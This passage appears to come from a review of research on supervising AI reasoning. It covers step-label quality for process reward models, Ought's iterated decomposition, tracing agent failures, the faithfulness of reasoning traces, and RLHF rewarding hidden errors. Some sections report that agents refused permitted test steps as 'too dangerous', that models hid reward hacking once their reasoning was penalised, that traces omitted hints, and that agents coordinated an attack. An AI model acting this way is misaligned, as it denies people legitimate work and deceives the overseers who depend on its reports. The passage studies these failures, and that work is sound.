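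This measures how promising a step is, not whether it is correct. Solution B to the bakery problem starts with 7 × 12 = 74. A model that continues from there may notice the error and fix it, or make a second error that cancels the first. If this happens once in eight attempts, the hard rule labels the false step as good. On a difficult problem, a correct first step can get a bad label because the model never reaches the right answer.

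More continuations can make the first kind of mistake more common. If each continuation has probability *r* of reaching the right answer, the chance that at least one of *k* does so is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*. For a wrong step from which the model recovers one time in ten, this chance is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Wang, Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they labelled 160 steps from school arithmetic by hand. The hard rule matched their labels on 86% of the steps with four continuations, but became less accurate with more.

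Later work has tried to allow for this noise. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the number of successful continuations to estimate how likely a "good" label is to be false. Label quality also depends on the model that writes the continuations. Wang, Li and colleagues got better labels from larger models, but *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that labels are too high when a model corrects earlier mistakes as it continues.

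Continuations also use a lot of computing. At eight per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 of them. They take about 22,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes) per solution, calculated from averages in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A model judge that reads the solution and comments on each step writes about 1,900. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) avoids continuations by measuring how much each step raises the model's probability of giving the gold answer rather than a wrong one. This takes over 80% less time and computing, but it still measures how promising each step is.

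### Better at finding errors, worse at picking answers

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared human and automatic labels at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. They trained the same small Qwen model on each kind of label and gave the resulting process reward models two tests.

In the first test, the models had to find the earliest wrong step in ProcessBench solutions that experts had labelled. The score combines the share of faulty solutions in which a model finds that step with the share of correct solutions that it accepts. In the second test, the models chose one of eight attempts at each problem, and a program checked the final answer.

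| Source of the step labels | Labelled solutions | Finding the first error (score out of 100) | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Continuations, Qwen's own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Continuations, public Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| No reward model, most common answer | – | – | 66.2% |

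Human labels were best for finding errors, even though they covered the fewest solutions. For picking answers, they did worst among the first three rows, but the public Math-Shepherd data did worse than all three. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe human labels as the worst for this task. The differences on this test are small, and none of the four reward models did as well as taking the most common answer.

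The two rankings can differ because the second test ignores reasoning. Suppose a model attempts the bakery problem twice, producing solution B, in which two errors cancel out, and another solution that correctly calculates 84 but then writes 84 − 30 = 44. A reward model that is good at finding errors will give both a low score and could choose either. A reward model that predicts whether a solution will reach the right answer will choose B, which the test counts as a success.

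Zhang and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in the ProcessBench solutions that had right answers but wrong steps. On average across four sets of problems, the model trained on human labels found the wrong step in 38.2% of these solutions, while the model trained on Math-Shepherd data found it in 3.8%. The result for human labels is better than one might expect, given how few trace errors PRM800K contains.

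The difference between promise and correctness also shows up on hard problems. The model trained on Qwen's continuation data passed only 41.3% of sound solutions to olympiad problems, while the one trained on human labels passed 87.3%. This would happen if the model that wrote the continuations often failed to finish a hard problem from a correct step. On GSM8K's school problems, which are easy to finish, the model trained on continuations scored higher than the one trained on human labels, 74.0 against 68.2.

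Human labels may have done worse at picking answers partly because of which model wrote the labelled solutions. GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, while Qwen models wrote both Qwen's training solutions and the eight attempts in the test. Wang, Li and colleagues gave a similar explanation when their automatic labels beat PRM800K at picking answers written by LLaMA models. They also had four times as much data, and they acknowledged that a fuller comparison was still needed.

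### Model labels, human checks

Filtered automatic labels soon outperformed human labels, even at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which a model judge and the continuations agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of their 860,000 solutions, but the rest were as useful for finding errors as the full set with the judge's labels. A small process reward model built with the same filter scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. It also picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, slightly more often than majority vote.

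Duan and colleagues also automated the choice of what to label. Their process reward model makes several predictions for each step, and they sent a solution to a model judge only if these predictions disagreed or were close to undecided. With half the labels, they matched the result of labelling everything. Their selection depends only on the reward model's uncertainty, whereas OpenAI's method needed a gold answer to establish that a convincing solution was wrong. The newer method could therefore in principle help with proofs and other free-form output.

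They also found that training on one solution to each of 100,000 problems gave a ProcessBench score of 67.3, compared with 57.5 for PRM800K, which has several solutions to each of far fewer problems. They conclude that the variety of problems matters more than the number of labels. In the cost formula, this would mean spending on a larger *N* rather than a larger *n*. However, their labels came from a strong reasoning model instead of people, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

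People still supply the labels that researchers use to test these systems. Most of the olympiad solutions in Hard2Verify have no short answer to check. Qwen's largest process reward model scored 37.3 at finding the first error in these solutions, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench. GPT-5 scored highest of the 29 models tested, with 69.7. Weaker models accepted almost every step. Pandit and colleagues describe one solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. The human annotators rejected the step, but a model judge accepted it.

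The drop from 78.3 to 37.3 partly reflects stricter marking. The annotators failed any step without enough justification, while the process reward model had learned from short-answer problems, where a solution can skip a justification and still reach the right answer.

The 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* still describes getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human work as the central challenge for process reward models. Human labelling continues for some newer tasks. *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, a guide to the Potato annotation software, describes a tool based on PRM800K for labelling the actions of AI agents. By default, the rater clicks on the first wrong step and the software marks every earlier step as correct.

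Models now do this labelling more often than people do. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026), GPT-5.6 rates a step's validity separately from the progress it makes, whereas OpenAI's raters had to combine the two in one label.

People then check a sample of the labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), which covers models that write software tests, reports that researchers reviewed 450 automatic step labels and corrected 46 (10.2%). The reviewers started from the existing labels, which may have led them to accept some they would not have chosen themselves. Such a check can be used to correct an overall average statistically, but it does not fix the labels that nobody reviewed.

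An overall agreement rate can also hide large differences between kinds of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a model to label the steps of systems that search for documents before answering a question. The researchers labelled 50 traces themselves and agreed with the model on 84% of the steps. In a second check, by a frontier model, kappa was 0.82 for steps that give an answer and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for the reasoning in between, where the question was whether a passage provides "new useful information".

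## Tracing a wrong answer back to the step that caused it

OpenAI's raters marked where a solution first went wrong, and the researchers trained a model on those marks. A developer can also use that kind of information to repair the failed step directly. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) did this with programs that answer questions about scientific papers. When an answer was wrong, a person read the program's intermediate results to find out why, then rewrote the part at fault.

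### Splitting a task into parts a person can check

The researchers worked at Ought, a non-profit that was building Elicit, an AI research assistant. In a 2018 talk, Ought described what it called factored cognition. One person gets a question and a short time to work on it, perhaps 15 minutes. They can answer, take notes or pass sub-questions to other people, who see only the sub-question and anything attached to it. This turns a large problem into a tree of small ones, with a record of the information available at each point. Ought acknowledged in the talk that some thinking may not divide this way. Someone who solves a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook relies on concepts built up over the earlier exercises, and it is unclear how a series of people working 15 minutes each could do the same.

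In Ought's later programs, a language model answers each small question in a separate call. To find out what placebo a medical trial used, a program might make one call to find the relevant paragraph and another to answer from it. The second call receives only what the first passes on, so the record shows what the answer could have depended on. A reasoning trace that a model writes in one go isn't guaranteed to show this.

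Ought (2022) argued that developers should supervise a system's process and not only its outcomes. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold. Ought gave two reasons for treating AI systems the same way. First, the outcome of a thirty-year forecast or a policy decision comes too late to learn from, so people can only judge the reasoning. Second, a system trained to score well on some measure of success may eventually do so by corrupting the measure.

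Neither reason implies that supervising the process gives better scores, and Ought conceded that training a whole system on its results can almost always improve any single metric. Ought still hoped that process-based systems would last, because their components would reject changes that made them harder to understand. One commenter on Ought's essay doubted this, since the people maintaining such a system would face strong pressure to optimise for results and had no obvious reason to build in that safeguard. Another replied that they would have a reason, because a system optimised only for results might behave badly in unfamiliar situations.

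### The loop and the trace viewer

Reppert and colleagues call their method iterated decomposition. The developer starts with the simplest program that splits the task and runs it on cases with gold answers. They grade the outputs, by hand or with a model, and read the records of the failures to find which call went wrong. Then they change that part, such as by splitting it further, giving it more context or rewording its prompt, and run the program again. They repeat this until the results are good enough or they run out of time or money.

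One run can involve thousands of calls, so Ought built a viewer, the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE). It records the inputs and outputs of each function in the program and displays them in three linked views. A tree shows the calls in the order they ran. A table lists all the calls to one function, so a developer can compare, for example, the model's verdicts on every paragraph of a paper. A third pane shows a selected call in full, including its source code and the exact prompt, with colours marking the text the program inserted.

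### Did the trial use a placebo?

A placebo imitates a treatment without its active ingredient, so participants cannot tell which group they are in. The use of a placebo affects how far readers of medical research can trust a trial's result. Ought's program had to classify each trial by whether it used a placebo and describe any placebo used. The researchers graded each trial separately because one paper can report several.

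Two hired workers wrote each gold answer separately, and an Ought staff member settled the final version, usually after substantial changes. The researchers also corrected gold answers whenever they noticed a mistake during grading. This could slightly favour the program, since people are more likely to recheck a gold answer when the program's output disagrees with it.

The first version of the program used a small ranking model to pick the most relevant paragraph and an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, to answer from it. It classified 34 of 48 trials correctly, or 71%, but always answering "no placebo" would have scored 58%, because 28 of the trials had none. The program correctly described 5 of the 20 placebos.

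All 14 misclassified trials did have a placebo, and in every one the search step had missed the passage that stated this most clearly. In ten, the program found no evidence of a placebo. In the other four, it found a mention but no full description. For a trial of vitamin C in patients with sepsis, it picked a results paragraph that compared the vitamin C group with "the placebo group". The description, an infusion of dextrose in water without the vitamin, was elsewhere in the paper.

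A careful reader would have known from that results paragraph that the trial had a placebo. In these four cases the answering step also failed, and fixing either step could have corrected the classification. Reppert and colleagues focused on the search step, which was sensible given the other ten cases, but the record alone does not show that it was the only cause.

The records also showed why the descriptions were poor. In 14 of the 15 failures, the program had already determined that there was no placebo, so it never produced a description. Any description would have failed anyway, because the search had not found the necessary text. The program correctly described five of the six placebos it recognised. The 25% score was therefore a poor measure of how well the model could describe a placebo from the right passage.

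### What the repair changed

The researchers based the new classifier on how they read such papers themselves. In one line of reasoning, it identified the arms of the trial (the groups that received different treatments), then checked whether any arm looked like a placebo and, if so, whether participants could tell which arm they were in. In the other, it checked every paragraph for evidence that the trial had used a placebo and combined the answers. To describe the placebo, the new program used several highly ranked paragraphs instead of one.

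| Method | Classification (48 trials) | Description (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| First version, one paragraph | 71% | 25% |
| As much of the paper as fits in one prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Revised program | 98% | 65% |
| Keyword rule | 94% | 10% |

When the researchers read the new records, they found that almost all of the improvement in classification came from checking every paragraph. The reasoning about trial arms contributed almost nothing because whenever the model identified a likely placebo arm, it also judged that participants might be able to tell the arms apart, so it returned "unclear".

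In one published record, the placebo in a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin came in an identical bottle with an identical label, but the model still answered that participants could tell which arm they were in. The program gave the right final answer because the paragraph check outvoted this mistake. Checking final answers cannot detect this kind of trace error, and the researchers found the pattern only because they also inspected runs that had succeeded.

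The revised program classified only two more trials correctly than the keyword rule, which weakens the case for the method. The rule answers "no placebo" if the paper contains a term such as "open-label". Otherwise it answers "placebo" if that word appears, and copies out the first sentence containing it as the description. Once inspection had shown that the search was missing obvious passages, an ordinary text search fixed most of the problem. But the rule described only two of the 20 placebos correctly, so the more elaborate program was useful for the harder task of describing them.

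The samples are small. With 13 correct descriptions out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%. It is also unclear how independent the test was. The paper describes the test set as held out, but the 14 and 15 errors it diagnoses exactly match the first version's error counts on that set. If the researchers used those diagnoses to design the repair, they measured the improvement partly on cases they had already studied.

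The researchers got a more reassuring result when they applied a method they had developed on medical trials to 100 questions about papers on language processing. Accuracy rose from 38% to 69%.

They had developed that method mainly on a question about adherence, or how many participants kept to their treatment. To measure how much error the search step caused, they gave the answering step the correct paragraphs and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, so bad searching accounted for 24 percentage points of error, and 23 points remained even with perfect searching. The best revised program reached 70%. It wrongly said that adherence was "not mentioned" 18 times, down from 51, but it reported adherence information that wasn't there 12 times, up from 6.

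Both this experiment and the loop itself require gold answers, which the developer uses to decide which runs to open and to know what the program should have found. Reppert and colleagues acknowledge that they always had them. These case studies therefore do not test Ought's strongest argument for supervising process, which concerned tasks whose outcomes nobody can observe. Without gold answers, a developer could still read the steps, but would have to judge each one on its merits, as step raters do.

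### Reading the records of agents

By 2025, much of this work had moved to agents, language models that work through many steps, such as searching the web or running code. Ought's developers knew what each model call was for because they had written the decomposition themselves. An agent largely chooses its own steps, so the evaluator has to reconstruct its plan before looking for the mistake.

Reading an agent's logs can change how researchers interpret its score. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes unexpectedly low scores on a cybersecurity test. Researchers read some of the failed runs and found that the agent had sometimes declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway, so the low scores did not necessarily show that it lacked the skill. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), researchers used a language model to search agents' logs and found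 a major bug in the software around one agent. They had already finished evaluating that agent and had to remove it from their analysis.

Finding the cause of one failure takes longer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error in a failed run as the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success:

*t*\* = the smallest *t* such that correcting step *t*, and adjusting the later steps to match, turns failure into success

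In the vitamin C example, this definition selects the search step only because it came before the answering step. The annotator also has to imagine a run that never happened. In 2024, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested corrections on real runs. It reviewed about 150 failures of a GPT-4o agent and picked ten in which the agent had abruptly jumped to a conclusion that its evidence did not support. When staff removed that type of failure by hand, four of the ten attempts succeeded and six still failed.

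Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, finding the decisive errors in the 184 failed runs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected. They were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their own labels. If an agent had used a website, the experts had to visit it to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

Marking every error takes longer. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) report in *TRAIL* that a first reading of a run took 30 to 40 minutes, and that four rounds of checking brought the total to nearly two hours. The annotators marked 841 errors in 148 runs. They did not check outside sources, which would have added time.

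### Agreement on the cause

People agree fairly well on whether an agent succeeded, but much less on where a long run went wrong. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of graduate students judged whether agents had completed tasks on a computer, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.77 to 0.88 depending on the agent. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science students annotated failed runs averaging 156 steps. Two students reading the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time.

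One example shows how two people could find the same mistake but label different steps. An agent planning a trip recorded nightly prices as if they covered two nights. It did this for several properties, at steps 73 to 77, and eventually chose the one at step 74. The official label is step 73, so an annotator who traced the error from the chosen property back to step 74 would count as wrong. But small differences like this explain only a small part of the disagreement. Allowing a difference of five steps raises agreement to 50.3%, and 38.1% of the pairs were more than 20 steps apart.

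Annotators do better when they have firmer evidence. In *CodeTracer* (2026), they worked backwards from the output of a failing software test, step by step, to find what had caused the error. They also had a reference solution and could run the code. Their kappa for the critical step was 0.73. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators judged each of 1,373 steps for any error, not just the decisive one, and their multi-rater kappa was 0.538. The tasks and agents differ, so comparing these figures doesn't isolate the benefit of a failing test, but having one probably helps for the same reason that gold answers helped Ought.

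The best automatic method that Zhang, Feng and colleagues tried found the step officially labeled as the cause of the wrong answer in 24.1% of runs. Two people often disagree about which step that is, so a perfect score may not be a meaningful target. Experts settled the disagreements to produce the official labels, and the researchers dropped 60 of 1,200 runs, some because they remained ambiguous.

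### Letting a model read first

Better displays might save time. In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 developers 20 minutes to diagnose a failed run from its chronological log, and 20 minutes to diagnose a different run with a tool that summarises the agents' plans and actions in layers. The developers reported an average of 2.25 failures with the plain log and 3.67 with the summaries. Three developers examined each run under each condition, and all three found the same failure in 20% of cases with the plain log and 58% with the summaries.

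The study had no gold answers for the failures, so it cannot show that the additional findings were right. The tool labels plans and actions as failed based on a language model's account of the run. Developers who see the same labels would tend to report the same failures even if the labels were wrong. The developers' confidence rose from 3.42 to 4.50 out of 5, which would be a drawback if the summaries misled them. ICE showed developers the original calls and let them interpret the calls themselves.

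When runs are long, annotators have little choice but to accept a model's help in finding errors. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged about 65,000 tokens. A model first proposed where the errors might be, and a person then checked the proposals and could correct or discard them. Only one person labelled each run, so agreement between annotators could not be measured.

In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined a much larger case, in which an agent and its 79 sub-agents produced almost 13 million tokens while writing a machine-learning paper. Reading all of it once would take about 650 hours, assuming 250 words a minute and three words for every four tokens. Their software uses models to label what the agents were doing at each stage and links every label to the original text. The labels showed a lot of operational work and writing but little sustained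 development of hypotheses. They warn that a label can be wrong even when several models agree on it.

Reppert and colleagues had expected models to take over the diagnosis eventually. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Claude annotated all 96 runs, with a separate instance reading each one. A program confirmed that every record had the required format but did not check whether the diagnosis was right. Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the runs.

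This reliance on models is more serious when people are investigating misconduct. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents had coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One reader objected that the investigators had to analyse the transcripts with a model responsible for some of the bad behaviour, and argued that this method would fail if models were cooperating to deceive people. Investigators can use links to the original text to check the passages a model selects, but they have to read the rest to find what it left out.

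## What readers can learn from a model's written reasoning

People often read a reasoning trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. But unlike the recorded calls in Ought's programs, a trace may be unfaithful, leaving out something the answer depended on. Readers can also misunderstand a faithful trace, for example by missing a wrong step. More careful reading helps only with misunderstandings, because a reader can't find a cause that the trace leaves out.

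### Testing whether a trace is faithful

To test faithfulness, researchers usually change something and see whether the answer and the explanation change together. In the most common test, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the answer moves to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should mention the hint rather than present C as the result of an ordinary calculation.

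In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, metadata and information the model should not have had. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases, the lowest share, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%, the highest. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used the same kinds of hint and found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

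Small differences between models mean little here. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about the user's opinion, agreement between two classifiers was as low as a kappa of 0.06. But the gap between the best and worst models is about 50 points, which is too large for classification alone to explain.

A high score is also limited evidence of faithfulness, since a trace that mentions the hint may still be unfaithful about everything else. Scores can depend on the kind of hint too. In an experiment with logic puzzles that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so someone reading those traces would almost never have learned that the model had help with a right answer.

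Other tests change the trace itself. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces short, added mistakes or reworded them, then checked whether the model's answer changed. Suppose we changed 84 to 94 in solution A to the bakery problem and let the model finish. An answer of 64 would show that the model relied on the written number, while 54 would suggest that it used something else or corrected the mistake without comment. Lanham and colleagues found that the trace influenced the answer much more in some tasks than in others, so a model may depend on its written working for one kind of question and hardly at all for another.

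Researchers can also use a probe, a small program trained to predict something from the model's internal activity. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted this as well as a language model that read the entire finished trace, and probes applied after the reasoning predicted it better than the language model did.

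### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

Training can change how much readers can learn from a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, also called a reward hack, is a way to get a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that works only on the tests. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

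Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model, and the 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared. Meanwhile, solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests the penalty caused the change in wording.

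A person who read only the traces would have concluded that the model was learning not to cheat. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the number rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A reader who found every mention of a shortcut would have counted about 10% fewer, and one who relied on the vocabulary would have seen a 61% drop. Both would have thought that cheating was decreasing when it was increasing. They would have had to examine the solutions to discover the mistake.

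A model's written reasoning can omit shortcuts the model used, even when training doesn't penalise the text. Young reports that when Chen, Benton and colleagues trained models only on outcomes, the models learned to exploit hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Readers may learn less from the written reasoning of newer models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, a technique that improved the performance of OpenAI's Astra model also makes it reveal less of its "thinking".

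### Raw traces and summaries

Many users never see the raw trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries, while DeepSeek-R1 shows the full text. Outside researchers who want to study raw traces therefore often use DeepSeek or Qwen models, and their results may not apply to models whose traces they cannot see.

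A shorter text can leave out information a reader needs. Young searched for keywords that acknowledge a hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Someone who reads only the explanation given with the answer would miss most of these acknowledgements. Summaries of the reasoning may preserve more, since a final answer is not a summary.

### Can people tell which steps mattered?

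In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones. They used traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 on school word problems. To find the true influences, they removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later one. If the meaning of the later sentence changed, they counted the removed sentence as an influence.

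Eighty people with a degree each answered 50 questions. Every question showed a reasoning trace up to a target sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. Participants also saw how the target would have begun without the influential sentence. They averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Neither a technical background nor more time on a question made a significant difference to accuracy. The most popular answer was right for only 40% of the questions.

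In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model instead started to plan what to find first. Removing the earlier sentence that gives the distance, which is an obvious choice, did not change the target's meaning, presumably because the model could still get the distance from the question.

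Someone who chose the sentence with the distance would have identified what justifies the target, but not what led the model to write it. The 29% average is therefore good evidence that people struggle to infer a model's process from its text, but not that they misjudge its arithmetic. The average also depends on the mix of models, since participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9%, below chance, on Qwen3's.

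Readers may judge a model's reasoning by signs that work better for human reasoning. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) finds that people reason less coherently when they get a problem wrong, and that they sometimes say they are bad at such problems. Model traces differ less between right and wrong answers, and can stay coherent when the reasoning fails.

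The traces most useful for training a model may be unpleasant to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models to answer questions about overlapping events. They compared training on raw DeepSeek-R1 traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and correct traces generated by a program. The raw traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models.

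The researchers then had 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace, rate five examples. Raw traces scored 3.46 out of 5 for how easily people could follow each step, while the program's traces scored 4.84. Raw traces also scored 4.65 for mental demand, while every other kind scored below 3. These ratings are opinions, so there is no chance level to compare them with, and they do not show whether people understood what they read.

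### Can people find the errors?

People do much better when they only have to find a wrong step in a short trace. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) took GPT-5 solutions averaging about four steps, planted errors in some, and showed them to 50 people in six formats. When the solutions were presented as plain step-by-step text, participants located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the correct solutions. Random guessing among four steps, "no error" and "cannot determine" would locate about 17% of the errors.

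Participants did worse with the most popular format, which starts with a plan. They found 57.1% of its errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of its correct traces. But the samples are small, and 95.5% is probably 21 errors out of 22. Participants could also compare versions, because they saw the same problem in all six formats and only some contained an error.

Errors are harder to notice when there is no calculation to check. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one explanation of a moral judgement about a scene and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They flagged 69.0% of explanations with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail, and 39.4% of those that left out an important step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations, which is a better baseline for these rates than the 50% expected from random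 guessing.

Omissions were also the most common flaw in explanations that six models wrote without planted errors. Confident wording reduced the odds that readers reported an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording.

Palod and colleagues tested whether a trace helps people decide if an answer is right. The participants were five groups of 25 high-school graduates. Each person got eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with DeepSeek-R1's answers. Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

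| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The table only partly supports this, because people who saw the full trace accepted more right answers than those who saw no trace, but about the same share of wrong ones. With roughly 200 judgements per group, the difference between 53.8% and 60.4% could also be due to chance.

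More worryingly, they found that readers judged answers less accurately after saying that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. In those cases, readers accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said the trace had not helped, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Readers also found the one-sided argument helpful more often than the full trace (83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5%). A different model had written that argument after the answer was known, so it could not have been a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached the answer.

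### How long reading takes

Long traces are expensive to read. A trace of 20,000 tokens has about 15,000 words, which take an hour at the reading speed assumed earlier for agents' logs:

20,000 × 0.75 / 250 words a minute = 60 minutes

This does not include any checking. If sentences average 20 words, the trace has 750 of them. If half contain something to check, and each check takes 40 seconds, the pace of the OpenAI rater whose record appeared earlier, checking adds more than four hours. Double grading 100 such traces would take 200 hours for the reading alone.

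Most of the reader experiments avoided this problem by using short texts. Palod and colleagues showed full traces, but expected participants to finish all eight problems in about 20 minutes. That leaves two and a half minutes per problem, enough to read about 600 words, so participants probably skimmed any long trace.

Reasoning traces can be hard to follow as well as long. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users examined a trace that contained errors. Many found such traces too long and repetitive, and several could not connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) automatically scores traces on length, repetition and backtracking, and on whether a weaker model can continue from a partial trace. This is much cheaper than asking people,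 but a weaker model's success does not show that a person would understand the text.

### Grading the trace as an argument

One reply to unfaithfulness is that a grader can ignore it, because a proof is valid or invalid however its writer found it. Lim and colleagues treat traces this way, as something for people to check rather than a record of the model's computation. Even if a hint led a model to option C, a complete and correct derivation of C in the trace gives the reader good reason to believe that C is right.

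Reading the text is enough when it contains everything needed to establish the conclusion, as a proof or calculation should. But a long raw trace is still awkward to grade, because the reader has to separate the argument from abandoned attempts. *ReasoningFlow* finds that how often errors go unused depends on the model and the subject. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and for models without long reasoning, the share was low in competition mathematics but significantly higher on graduate-level science questions. Failing every trace with a false step would therefore be much harsher on some models and subjects than on others. Grading a clean solution written afterwards is usually more sensible, since an argument does not have to record how the model found the answer.

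Diagnoses and research recommendations depend on weighing evidence, so the reasoning behind them can mislead by leaving evidence out. For example, a model told that a senior doctor suspects pneumonia might list the patient's fever, cough and shadow on the X-ray but omit the swollen leg and recent long flight that suggest a blood clot in the lung. Every sentence would be true, and a grader could find the omission only by returning to the patient's notes. Asking for arguments on both sides may help. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, the group that saw both accepted the fewest wrong answers.

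Grading the argument is also not enough when the question is about the model itself, such as whether it could solve the problem without a hint or whether it cheats. To find out, evaluators have to change the input and run the model again, or examine what it did. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that traces can still be informative for monitoring even when they are not fully faithful. A trace that describes a shortcut is good evidence that the model took one, but the lack of any mention is much weaker evidence that it did not. In Google's training run, this second kind of evidence became less reliable as training went on.

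## Raters persuaded by wrong answers

Palod and colleagues asked a model to write one-sided arguments, but models can also become persuasive without being asked, because developers often train them on people's approval. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters judge a set of outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements. The developers then adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher.

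This rewards correctness only as far as raters can recognise it. Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers, 20% of wrong answers with an obvious error, and 80% of wrong answers with a well-hidden one. Suppose also that after training, the model produces each kind of answer in proportion to how many of them raters approved:

| Kind of answer | Raters approve | Share before training | Share after training |
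|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| Wrong, obvious error | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| Wrong, hidden error | 80% | 25% | 29% |

Training has made the model right more often, but most of its wrong answers now have hidden errors, and raters accept 68% of wrong answers, up from 50%. This can happen without any intention to deceive if raters miss some errors more often than others. If the model has no way to find the right answer, it can gain approval only by making its errors harder to see.

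### Approval without correctness

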